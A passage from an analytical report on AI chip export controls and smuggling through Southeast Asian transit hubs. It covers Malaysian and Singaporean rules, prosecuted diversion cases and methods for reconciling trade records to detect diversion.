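Twelve days later, The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reported that the requirement would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. MITI would also collect information about Chinese customers, which it didn't yet have. The requirement wasn't yet a legal duty in December 2026, because the Digital Ministry expects to present its data-center bill to parliament in 2027.

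The disclosures could supply the import record that the directive lacks. If data centers reported 10,000 imported GPUs and MITI had issued permits for 1,000 to leave, inspectors should be able to find the other 9,000, except any that owners had documented as destroyed. But the count would miss chips that went to a distributor's warehouse and never reached a data center. Operators that only provide space and power may also have trouble reporting on their tenants. MBSB Research analyst Royce Tan told The Star that they may know little about who uses the computers, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators.

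Electricity data won't fill these gaps. Tom's Hardware, as cited by The Vanguard USA, considers it "virtually impossible" to count a facility's accelerators from its power consumption. Inspectors could still use a sudden fall in consumption to decide where to look. Tom's Hardware also noted that Johari hadn't said whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers. If they don't, an operator could ship out a new GPU, replace it with an old one and report the same total.

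### Singapore's position on other countries' controls

Singapore investigates breaches of its own laws and doesn't enforce other countries' export controls. Its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, stated this policy in a parliamentary reply, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). He also said the government expects companies to take foreign rules into account in their international business and doesn't condone using Singapore to circumvent those rules.

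In April 2025, Singapore Customs and the trade ministry issued a joint advisory promising action against "fraudulent or dishonest practices to evade export controls that they are subject to", according to WorldECR's *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025). Singapore had already charged three men with fraud that February.

The distinction matters most for chips that Singapore doesn't list. Suppose a trader in Singapore sells a B300 server to a company in Shanghai and declares Shanghai as the destination. If the server isn't on any Singapore list and the trader has no reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction, the trader has probably broken US law but not Singapore's. If the trader declares Malaysia instead, the false declaration is an offense whether or not Singapore would have allowed the sale to Shanghai. Prosecutors can bring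 the case without proving a violation of the EAR.

This gives Singapore a practical way to act against smugglers, because they usually have to lie to someone. It also makes the case depend on what the trader knew. If a server declared for Malaysia does go there before someone sends it on to China, investigators have to show that the trader knew, or should have known, about the second journey.

Transit hubs may also need evidence from abroad. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that officials sought help from Supermicro, an American server maker they believed was involved in the transactions. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said the company provided very little and that Singapore had told its US counterparts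 about the difficulty. A country can hardly check what a trader said about a server's journey if the manufacturer won't share its sales records.

### The hubs' objections and the case for checking

The main objection to enforcing US chip controls is sovereignty. The United States wrote the rules without the hubs' agreement and has changed them repeatedly. Malaysia and Singapore both say they don't enforce other countries' unilateral controls, and Malaysia wants access to Chinese AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, as well as Nvidia's. A government that wants chips from both countries can reasonably object to policing US restrictions on China.

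Singapore's port handles more than 40 million standard containers a year, most of which only change ships there. Officials can't inspect them all, and a permit requirement that delayed ordinary electronics would send some of this business elsewhere. Malaysia could also lose investment in data centers, which accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2 percent, of the investments it approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*.

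Ownership is also hard to check. Fulcrum reports that Chinese technology companies often use several layers of holding companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands, and these structures change. Several Southeast Asian regulators lack the staff and expertise to trace them. Fulcrum describes this as a bigger constraint for many governments than a lack of political will.

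Supporters of stricter checks reply that the hubs need American chips, which the United States will supply only if it trusts the hubs to keep them. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) argues that Singapore should move from "assumed trust" to "verified trust". It identifies warehouses as a particular weakness because people can relabel or reroute goods there between the entry and exit checks. It recommends using data to select suspicious shipments, which would also partly answer the objection about trade volume, since officials wouldn't have to stop every container.

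Malaysia's experience is a problem for this argument. Malaysia introduced its directive in July 2025, yet BIS still included the country in the November 2026 license requirement, alongside Singapore, which had no comparable chip rule. Malaysian officials could fairly ask what they gained. BIS might answer that a permit rule with an uncertain trigger and no import records hadn't reduced the risk enough. However, BIS says it will consider the quality of a country's controls when reviewing license applications. The hubs will have a better reason to spend money on checks if companies in countries with stronger controls start getting licenses faster.

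### How the six hubs compare

In the table, a "US-only chip" is one that falls under 3A090 or 4A090 but no Wassenaar entry. The table leaves out the special rules for weapons of mass destruction, except for Malaysia's, which are the basis of its chip control.

| Hub | Cargo that stays aboard | Cargo that changes ship or plane | Time limit in free zone | US-only chip on the local list? | Main record for the carrier or agent |
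|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | No license for most listed goods | Import and export licenses for listed goods; some air cargo exempt | None; the territory is a free port | No | Manifest; licenses for listed goods |
| Singapore | Permit only for more sensitive listed goods | Permit for listed goods, with an exemption in free trade zones | 45 days by sea or 21 by air to keep the exemption | No | Transport papers; permit if required |
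| Malaysia | 30-day notice and permit for AI chips; legal trigger disputed | Same | None in the directive | Covered by the directive, though not on the Strategic Items List | Assessment form with model, quantity, end user and route |
| Taiwan | Permit mainly for listed goods going to restricted areas | Same | Generally none | Not as such | Manifest; permit if required |
| United Arab Emirates | Permit for listed goods | Same | Generally none | Not as such | Customs declaration; permit for listed goods |
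| European Union | No permit unless authorities intervene | Same, if it remains transit | None; 90 days in temporary storage | Not as such; check the 2025 additions | Entry declaration; transit or re-export papers |

A US-only chip can therefore pass through most of these hubs without a local permit, even if it is going to a buyer that US law excludes. Suppose a distributor in Singapore sends a B300 server to Hong Kong, declares it truthfully, and has it trucked to Shenzhen. The distributor needs a US license for the re-export. But if the server is on neither hub's list and has no link to weapons, customs officers in Singapore and Hong Kong may have no local law to enforce. BIS can prosecute the distributor if it learns of the shipment, but neither hub has to report it.

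## How chips have been diverted along transit routes

In the criminal cases made public by December 2026, the accused usually told suppliers that a company in Southeast Asia or the United States would keep the servers, and rarely admitted in documents that they were going to China. The chips then passed through some of the same hubs as lawful transit cargo, although according to the paperwork they had already reached their destination. The announcements in the main cases don't mention anyone using a temporary-import or transit exemption.

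Most accounts of what the defendants did are allegations that haven't been tested at trial, but a Texas businessman, his company and a Taiwanese broker have pleaded guilty.

### A Thai order that never shipped

One scheme failed before any chips moved. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, of Hong Kong, and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that in October 2023 English ordered 750 servers from a California company for about $170 million, in the name of a Thai company. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a license for export to China. English signed a certification that the servers weren't going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the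 order.

That month, English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about its compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and replied that it was "odd" for nobody from the Thai company to be on the list. The chips' manufacturer then tried to verify the Thai end user but couldn't, and the sale fell through. A second order, for 500 servers, which English allegedly placed that April in the name of another Thai company, also fell through.

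A genuine Thai customer didn't need a US license for these servers at the time, so the three didn't need TMP or any other license exception. They only needed the seller to believe the buyer was genuine. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia cites the case as evidence that its due diligence works, since the would-be smugglers got no GPUs from it. The checks did work here, partly because of a careless email, but the case doesn't show how many better-prepared buyers got through.

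### Servers sold to Singapore and sent on to Malaysia

In the Singapore cases, the suppliers shipped the servers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) alleges that three senior officers of the Aperia group conspired to deceive Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025, telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would hold its servers and lease them out. Police say he controlled that company but claimed to be an employee.

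Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* values the servers at more than $390 million. It reports that police and customs officers raided premises and arrested the first three suspects in February 2025, after media reports that Singaporean intermediaries were moving Nvidia chips to China. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), the investigation covered 22 individuals and companies. Prosecutors charged Aperia International's chief financial officer in April 2026. In July, they added money-laundering charges and began prosecuting companies for the first time. Police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

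Singapore's fraud charges concern what the defendants told their suppliers, so the case doesn't depend on where the servers ended up. The Star's *One more individual with AI chip fraud charged* (2026) repeats the home affairs minister's earlier statement that the servers went on to Malaysia and that it wasn't clear whether they stayed there. At the time, a resale to Malaysia might not have needed a US license, but a shipment to China would have needed one.

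A later case may be of similar size. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national in connection with 917 allegedly smuggled servers. At $300,000 each, the servers would be worth about $275 million.

### GPUs relabeled in American warehouses

In December 2025, US authorities announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in which suspects allegedly lied about both the goods and the buyers. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods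 were and where they were going. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and routed them through Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China, less than a third of the headline figure.

The same announcement describes charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. In Gong's case, straw buyers allegedly told sellers that the GPUs were for customers in the United States or in countries where no license was needed. Workers at several American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the GPUs as generic computer parts. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped organize inspections of the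 relabeled goods for a Hong Kong logistics company and told inspectors not to mention China.

Nobody needed an exemption because the GPUs were bought inside the United States. A domestic sale isn't an export, so a seller that believed the buyer was American had no export license to check. Once the GPUs were in boxes labeled as ordinary parts, naming an exception on the export filing would only have drawn attention to them.

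The announcement doesn't explain how the investigation began, but officers had detained some equipment before the arrests. Yuan allegedly discussed what story his company should tell to get the equipment back. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

Hours after prosecutors announced the charges, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* reports that the defense hopes to use the policy change and that the judge has postponed the trial without setting a new date. Prosecutors reply that the 2025 shipments had no license. They seem legally right, because the new policy still requires a license for each exporter and didn't authorize earlier shipments. A jury may still find it harder to see the sales as dangerous.

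### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

The Supermicro case is the largest of the US prosecutions. On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of the company's Taiwan office, and outside broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says the company isn't a defendant.

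The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an alleged diversion route. A Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, from which they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

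Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks in April and May 2025. At $300,000 each, that would be about 1,700 servers, although an FBI official quoted in the announcement spoke only of "hundreds". News reports often give the value diverted as $2.5 billion, which is roughly what Company-1 spent on servers between 2024 and 2025. The shipments may have been rushed because BIS's AI Diffusion Rule was due to extend the license requirement worldwide on May 15.

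#### How the scheme got past the checks

Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to NonProArchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space.

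The leases explained where so many servers would run. An H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so $2.5 billion worth of them, or roughly 8,300, would need more than 80 megawatts, not counting cooling. A customer with that many servers needs a large data center, or has to explain convincingly why they are in a warehouse.

For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers, which looked like Supermicro's but didn't work. Prosecutors say the scheme used thousands of dummies. They allege that Sun and another broker reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. An inspector who only compared the stickers with a list could have concluded that every server was there.

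#### The status of the case

In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that month that Sun's sentencing was set for September 2027 and that Chang was still a fugitive. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena.

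The same article identifies Company-1 as Thai and names Alibaba as a recipient of the servers, which Alibaba denies. If Company-1 was Thai, a genuine sale to it would probably not have needed a license. But if the defendants intended from the start to send the servers to China, the first flight out of the United States was an unlicensed export to China.

### Other prosecutions and seizures

On October 1, 2026, prosecutors in California announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that he and others allegedly used false papers to send more than $300 million in servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes one alleged shipment of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, that went to Kuala Lumpur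 and then to a buyer based in China.

*Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) describes a Florida case in which four defendants allegedly used a front company, Janford Realtor, to buy and ship GPUs with falsified contracts and shipping documents. The company allegedly paid one vendor $2 million.

Taiwanese prosecutors also charged nine people in August 2026 with illegally exporting Supermicro servers to China. CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) reports that one of the nine worked for Nvidia.

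Sentences in these cases can be much shorter than the maximum. Lui faces up to 20 years in prison, but a federal court in California sentenced another defendant to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose subsidiary Malaysia is examining, could be a much larger case. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring systems flagged possible diversion. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited it. The US government has since confirmed a criminal investigation but hasn't announced any charges.

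### Which legal step failed

The four main cases and Lui's all involve a false end user. In the table, "false destination" means the papers hid where the goods were going, and "substitution" means someone replaced the goods with others.

| Case | Alleged route | Amount | Steps that failed | Status in public announcements and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai orders | United States to Thailand to China; nothing shipped | 750 servers, $170 million; later 500 more | False end user and destination | Three people charged in March 2026 |
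| Singapore fraud | Suppliers to Singapore to Malaysia; final destination unclear | More than $390 million | False end user | Four people and four companies prosecuted |
| Gatekeeper | United States to China and Hong Kong, partly through Singapore and Malaysia | At least $160 million, including attempts | False end user, destination and description | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; trial in the related case postponed |
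| Supermicro | United States to Taiwan to Southeast Asia to China | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in one period | False end user and destination; substitution during inspections | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw's trial due in March 2027; Chang reported at large |
| Lui | United States to Malaysia and Singapore to China | More than $300 million | False end user and destination | Charged in October 2026 |

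All five cases allegedly depended on a lie about the buyer. On the public record, none relied on a temporary-import or transit exemption. Prosecutors don't describe any of them as a broken transit, in which goods officially on their way to an approved country leave the route, or as a temporary movement that exceeded its time limit.

The smugglers had reason to avoid transit exemptions, because claiming one discloses that the goods are going on to another country, and an official may ask which one. By declaring a buyer in Thailand or Singapore instead, they could make a stop on the way to China look like the final destination.

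Substitution belongs in a separate category because the dummy servers were used to hide that the real ones had crossed a border, not to get them across.

### No proven abuse of an exemption

The Justice Department's announcements in the Supermicro, Gatekeeper and Thai cases and the Singapore police statements don't mention TMP, RPL, an ATA carnet or an in-bond entry. They therefore don't prove that anyone used such an exemption to divert AI chips.

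The closest example of diversion in transit is a series of seizures in Malaysia. Outlook India reports that on October 15, 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.1 million. The papers allegedly described the servers as electronic components for re-export to another Asian country. Officials linked the servers to a syndicate suspected of attempting five shipments, including one of 72 servers seized in June.

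Officials haven't disclosed where these servers came from or where they were going. The servers may have been moving under a transit procedure, or someone may have imported them and later tried to export them. In either case, the alleged lie was about what the boxes contained. A truthful description would have brought the shipment under Malaysia's directive on AI chips, as the trade ministry interprets it.

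The lack of proven cases is weak evidence that the exemptions are safe. Nobody has to tell BIS when a server sent abroad for repair fails to return, while buying thousands of new servers leaves invoices and bank transfers and raises questions among the seller's compliance staff. Investigators are therefore more likely to find schemes that involve large purchases than ones that misuse the repair exemption, even if both exist.

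Still, an exemption would have been poorly suited to the largest alleged schemes. Until November 2026, it was much easier to invent a customer in Malaysia or Thailand. TMP doesn't authorize a sale, and RPL allows replacement parts only one for one. To move 1,700 servers under the repair provision, a smuggler would have had to acquire them first and then explain why so many needed work abroad.

A false buyer in one of the five newly controlled countries now has to get a license application approved or pose as part of an American company. The repair provisions are still available there, so smugglers have more reason to use them than they did when these cases began. BIS can't tell from the old cases how often that will happen.

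### How many chips have been smuggled

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is a measure of computing power, so a B200 counts as more than two and an A100 as about a third of one. The blog post *Chip Smuggling* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) repeats Epoch's range and adds that these chips could make up a third of China's computing capacity.

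The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This figure is lower partly because it covers one year and counts chips rather than computing power. Neither organization could count hidden shipments directly, so both estimated totals from partial evidence and gave wide ranges.

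The criminal cases account for far fewer chips than Epoch estimates. If an eight-GPU server costs $300,000, then about 23,000 GPUs reached China, counting only $510 million from the Supermicro case, $50 million from Hsu's and $300 million from Lui's. Adding everything Company-1 bought and all the servers in the Singapore case raises the total to about 86,000. That is less than a third of Epoch's lowest figure, though the gap would be smaller if many of the servers contained B200s.

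Megaspeed could account for much of the difference. According to Outlook India, The Information alleged that a network linked to the company moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters couldn't verify this. If the allegation is correct, the network moved more chips than all the cases in the table combined.

Nvidia disputes that smuggling can work on this scale. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told reporters that the size and complexity of data centers make smuggling "extremely difficult and risky", and that the company doesn't support or repair restricted products. This objection is fair for a huge data center built entirely from stray GPUs, but less convincing for complete servers, which prosecutors allege most of these schemes involved. Independent repair shops in Shenzhen also offer some of the support that Nvidia withholds.

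The sums in press releases are often larger than the amounts diverted. Nothing was delivered under the $170 million Thai order, and less than a third of Hsu's $160 million reached China. Maruccia wrote in 2025 that smuggling had "effectively come to an end" after Beijing told Chinese companies to stop using foreign GPUs. The Malaysian seizures in 2026 suggest that he was too optimistic, although demand may have fallen.

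Even a precise total of smuggled chips wouldn't show how many had passed through a particular exemption. Suppose a GPU leaves Texas with no license requirement, changes owners in Singapore, travels to Penang for a genuine repair under TMP and then disappears. Months later it is running in Shenzhen. Epoch would count the GPU once, as smuggled, and nobody could tell from the chip itself whether the controls failed because the buyer in Singapore was false or because the chip never returned from Penang. Finding out would require the papers for every leg of the journey, matched to the chip's serial number.

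## Finding diversion in trade and company records

To find diversion in records, an analyst or compliance officer lists the declared movements, matches each departure to an arrival or a close-out, and investigates whatever doesn't match. A company can do this with its own files. An outside analyst usually has to work from published tenders, national trade statistics and customs records sold by commercial databases, each of which lacks important information.

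### Matching departures to arrivals

The analyst first has to decide whether to count servers or GPUs, a choice that matters most for large systems. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation, describes a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The price of about $3.5 million per system suggests complete racks rather than single servers. At 72 GPUs per rack, the order would cover 31,680 GPUs, but an analyst who assumed eight per system would count only 3,520.

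The analyst then lists each movement's date, sender, recipient, model, quantity and any recorded serial numbers. For temporary movements, the analyst also lists the date the goods are due back. The Texas company that sent 40 GPU modules to Penang would find 37 returns and three modules with no recorded return, and could ask the workshop about those three well before the one-year deadline.

A departure with no matching arrival can have an innocent explanation. The goods may still be on the way, the importer may have used a different tariff code, or one clerk may have counted servers and the other GPUs. These explanations are easy to check, so the analyst should rule them out before asking the carrier for the air waybill and the recipient for the import declaration. If the recipient can't produce the goods or explain where they went, the analyst has a case worth taking to BIS.

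Some leads come from advertisements. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes an October 2026 offer by Foshan Runli Technology, which claimed to have 80 B300 servers in Malaysia that it could send through Hong Kong to Russia. WireScreen, a company that analyzes Chinese corporate data, found trade records of Runli shipping semiconductors and servers to Russian companies. But the records didn't include the processor's manufacturer, so WireScreen couldn't confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips.

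### What C4ADS found in customs records

In September 2026, the American nonprofit C4ADS (2026) published *Covert Compute*, a study based on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

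C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the shipments contained A100s, H100s and products based on AD102. Nvidia uses AD102 in both data-center cards and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, so C4ADS's "restricted" chips may include some that aren't data-center processors.

The average shipment was worth $268,000, a little less than one eight-GPU server. This average is misleading because one Hong Kong importer, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million worth in a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If that day's trade is part of the $13.4 million, as the article implies, it accounts for about two-thirds of it. Some of the high-value records also had suspiciously round values and no weight, freight or insurance figures. An error in a few records could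 therefore change the total considerably, although the other shipments would still show a repeated route.

Some of the chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where test facilities could plausibly explain the shipment, and some of those then went on to Hong Kong. This resembles misuse of the testing exemption more closely than any of the criminal cases. TMP (a)(6) would have required the chips to go back after testing. Tom's Hardware calls the Southeast Asian route "technically legal", but sending an H100 on to Hong Kong requires a US license. The article doesn't report whether anyone claimed TMP or whether any testing took place.

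An earlier investigation, All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), found part of the same route. It used export records to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. In two of them, in July and October 2024, Etron Vietnam sent a total of 24 A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong, one of the two main importers in C4ADS's study. The agreement between the two studies is useful but isn't independent proof, because both groups relied on trade data and may have found some of the same declarations.

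To test the finding, an analyst could look for records of those 24 GPUs arriving in Vietnam, entering Hong Kong and moving anywhere afterward. A record of entry into Hong Kong would confirm that the goods had arrived there, but not who finally used them. BIS doesn't publish individual export licenses, so an outsider can't rule out that a shipment had one, although BIS's policy of denying most such applications made that unlikely.

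A search for model names also misses shipments that are falsely declared. The think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024, found that some smugglers relabeled shipments as tea or toys. A search for "H100" or "B300" would also have missed the 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026, which were allegedly declared as electronic components.

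C4ADS believes its figures "almost certainly understate" the true volume. At $30,000 per GPU, $13.4 million buys about 450 GPUs, a tiny fraction of the 290,000 H100-equivalents at the low end of the range in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). C4ADS's records are therefore much better evidence that the route exists than of how many chips have used it.

### Purchases by Chinese universities

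Procurement records can show where restricted chips end up. C4ADS examined contracts from July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026, and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Many of the chips appeared in larger orders from several vendors. In 2024, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for restricted chips and servers likely to contain them.

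C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives four examples, but not all of them document a GPU purchase. A state research institute awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University had only issued a tender for two A800s and ten RTX 4090s. Peking University's health science center ordered networking equipment, storage and a Huawei server, but the fact sheet doesn't name a GPU in that order. It also doesn't specify whether its total of 56 chips includes the twelve in the Shanghai tender. If those twelve are included, more than a fifth of the total hadn't yet been bought.

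The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners had won bids to supply institutions on the US Entity List, but it notes that an awarded contract doesn't prove delivery. Some of the tenders asked for Nvidia chips or equivalent specifications, though the records didn't show that every deal included them.

The chip model also affects what a purchase shows. An A100 may have entered China lawfully before the 2022 restrictions, but an H200 needed a license from the start. Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China* reports that Reuters found a record of Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the Entity List, buying two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). The record doesn't show whether the chips came from licensed exports earlier that year and then reached the university without authorization, or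 whether smugglers brought them into China.

Reuters also found five contracts under which the university rented access to restricted Nvidia chips. An analyst shouldn't add these chips to a count of imported GPUs without knowing where the servers are, because a server rented by several customers could be counted more than once.

### Mirror statistics

National trade statistics cover far more shipments than a search for named models does. Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. If Taiwan reported sending 10,000 servers to Malaysia and Malaysia reported receiving 8,000, an analyst would want to know what happened to the other 2,000.

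Trade statistics are a poor tool for finding diversion in transit because United Nations guidelines exclude goods that are only passing through a country. The guidelines also exclude most goods admitted temporarily, such as equipment for a trade fair, so shipments that use either exemption are often missing from the figures.

Suppose a Taiwanese exporter ships a server to Port Klang in Malaysia, where handlers load it onto another vessel bound for Jakarta. If the exporter names Malaysia as the last known destination, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. Malaysia treats the server as transit cargo and records no import. Indonesia records an import from Taiwan because the server was made there. Comparing Taiwan's export records with Malaysia's import records makes the server look missing, although it reached Jakarta as intended.

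Now suppose a smuggler tells the exporter that a Malaysian company will keep the server. Taiwan records the export, Malaysia records the import, and the two figures match. The smuggler then relabels the server as ordinary parts and sends it to China. The mirror comparison flags the honest shipment but not the diverted one, which follows the same pattern as most of the criminal cases.

Free zones add another gap in trade records. Some countries count goods as imports when they enter a free zone or customs warehouse, while others wait until the goods leave it for the domestic market. A server can sit in a zone for months after the exporter's government has recorded its departure. If it then goes to a third country, the country where it was stored may never count it as an import.

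#### What the tariff codes show

The tariff codes are too broad to isolate AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Nvidia classifies its AI servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators under 8473.30. The first code belongs to a heading that also covers laptops and tablets, and the second covers computer parts. The market report *GPU Market December 2024* (2024) identifies a more specific ten-digit code for GPUs, 8473.30.1180, but not all countries report at that level. The report therefore compares countries using the six-digit code, which also covers other computer parts.

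Two accounts of the same trade can differ. *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* put Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $1.87 billion in March 2025, up about 55,000 percent from March 2023. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* described the goods as GPUs and reported $1.96 billion for the same month, up about 3,400 percent over the same two years. The articles probably grouped the product codes differently. Laptops are unlikely to explain either increase. But both articles use only Taiwan's figures, which can't show whether the goods stayed in Malaysia.

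Nvidia's accounts don't show where its chips are shipped. The company broke down revenue by customers' billing addresses until November 2025, when it switched to the location of their headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* reports that the change revealed another $7.9 billion in 2024 billings to customers headquartered in China. Nvidia cautions that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination may all be in different places, so the $7.9 billion doesn't measure chip shipments to China, legal or illegal.

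### A reconciliation for one hub

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by counting what happened to the chips inside one country. The figures below are invented counts of individual GPUs for a hub that began importing advanced AI chips in 2023.

| Entry (invented figures) | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Chips in | 100,000 |
| Chips installed in data centers | 82,000 |
| Declared re-exports | 11,000 |
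| Stock in warehouses and workshops | 6,000 |
| Residual | 1,000 |

The residual is the number of GPUs imported, minus those installed, re-exported and in stock. Suppose an analyst assumes that each of the 12,500 servers a hub imported held eight GPUs, for a total of 100,000, and calculates a residual of 1,000. At $37,500 each, the missing GPUs would be worth $37.5 million. But if 375 of the servers (3 percent) held only four GPUs, the hub imported 98,500. The residual is then minus 500, so the hub appears to have 500 more GPUs than arrived.

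The other entries have errors too. Suppose the typical error is 3 percent for chips in, 2 percent for chips installed, 1 percent for re-exports and 5 percent for stock. These are errors of 3,000, 1,640, 110 and 300 GPUs. If they are independent, the analyst can combine them by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root:

√(3,000² + 1,640² + 110² + 300²) ≈ 3,400

The residual is therefore 1,000, give or take 3,400. About 6,900 GPUs, worth roughly $260 million, would have to be missing for the residual to reach twice the typical error, a common threshold for taking a discrepancy seriously. Some errors may also be deliberate. If smugglers replaced 1,000 GPUs with dummies and the data center still reported them as installed, the residual would be zero.

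The calculation is more useful for a single company. If all 1,000 missing GPUs belonged to an importer that had brought in 5,000, a fifth of its chips would be unaccounted for, far more than a 3 percent counting error could explain. An analyst with limited time should therefore reconcile the largest importers' records one by one before reconciling the national total.

In Megaspeed's case, a Bloomberg investigation found gaps between the company's declared data-center capacity and the amount of hardware it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. C4ADS puts those imports at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's article on the C4ADS study says all of this hardware went to China, but C4ADS gives the figure only for imports. Some of the hardware may be running in Southeast Asia or sitting in storage.

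Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* reports that Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals, which covered equipment orders, deposits, loans and data-center agreements. These documents provide no evidence that hardware reached China, but they don't rule it out either. To check, investigators would need delivery records and a count of the servers at each site.

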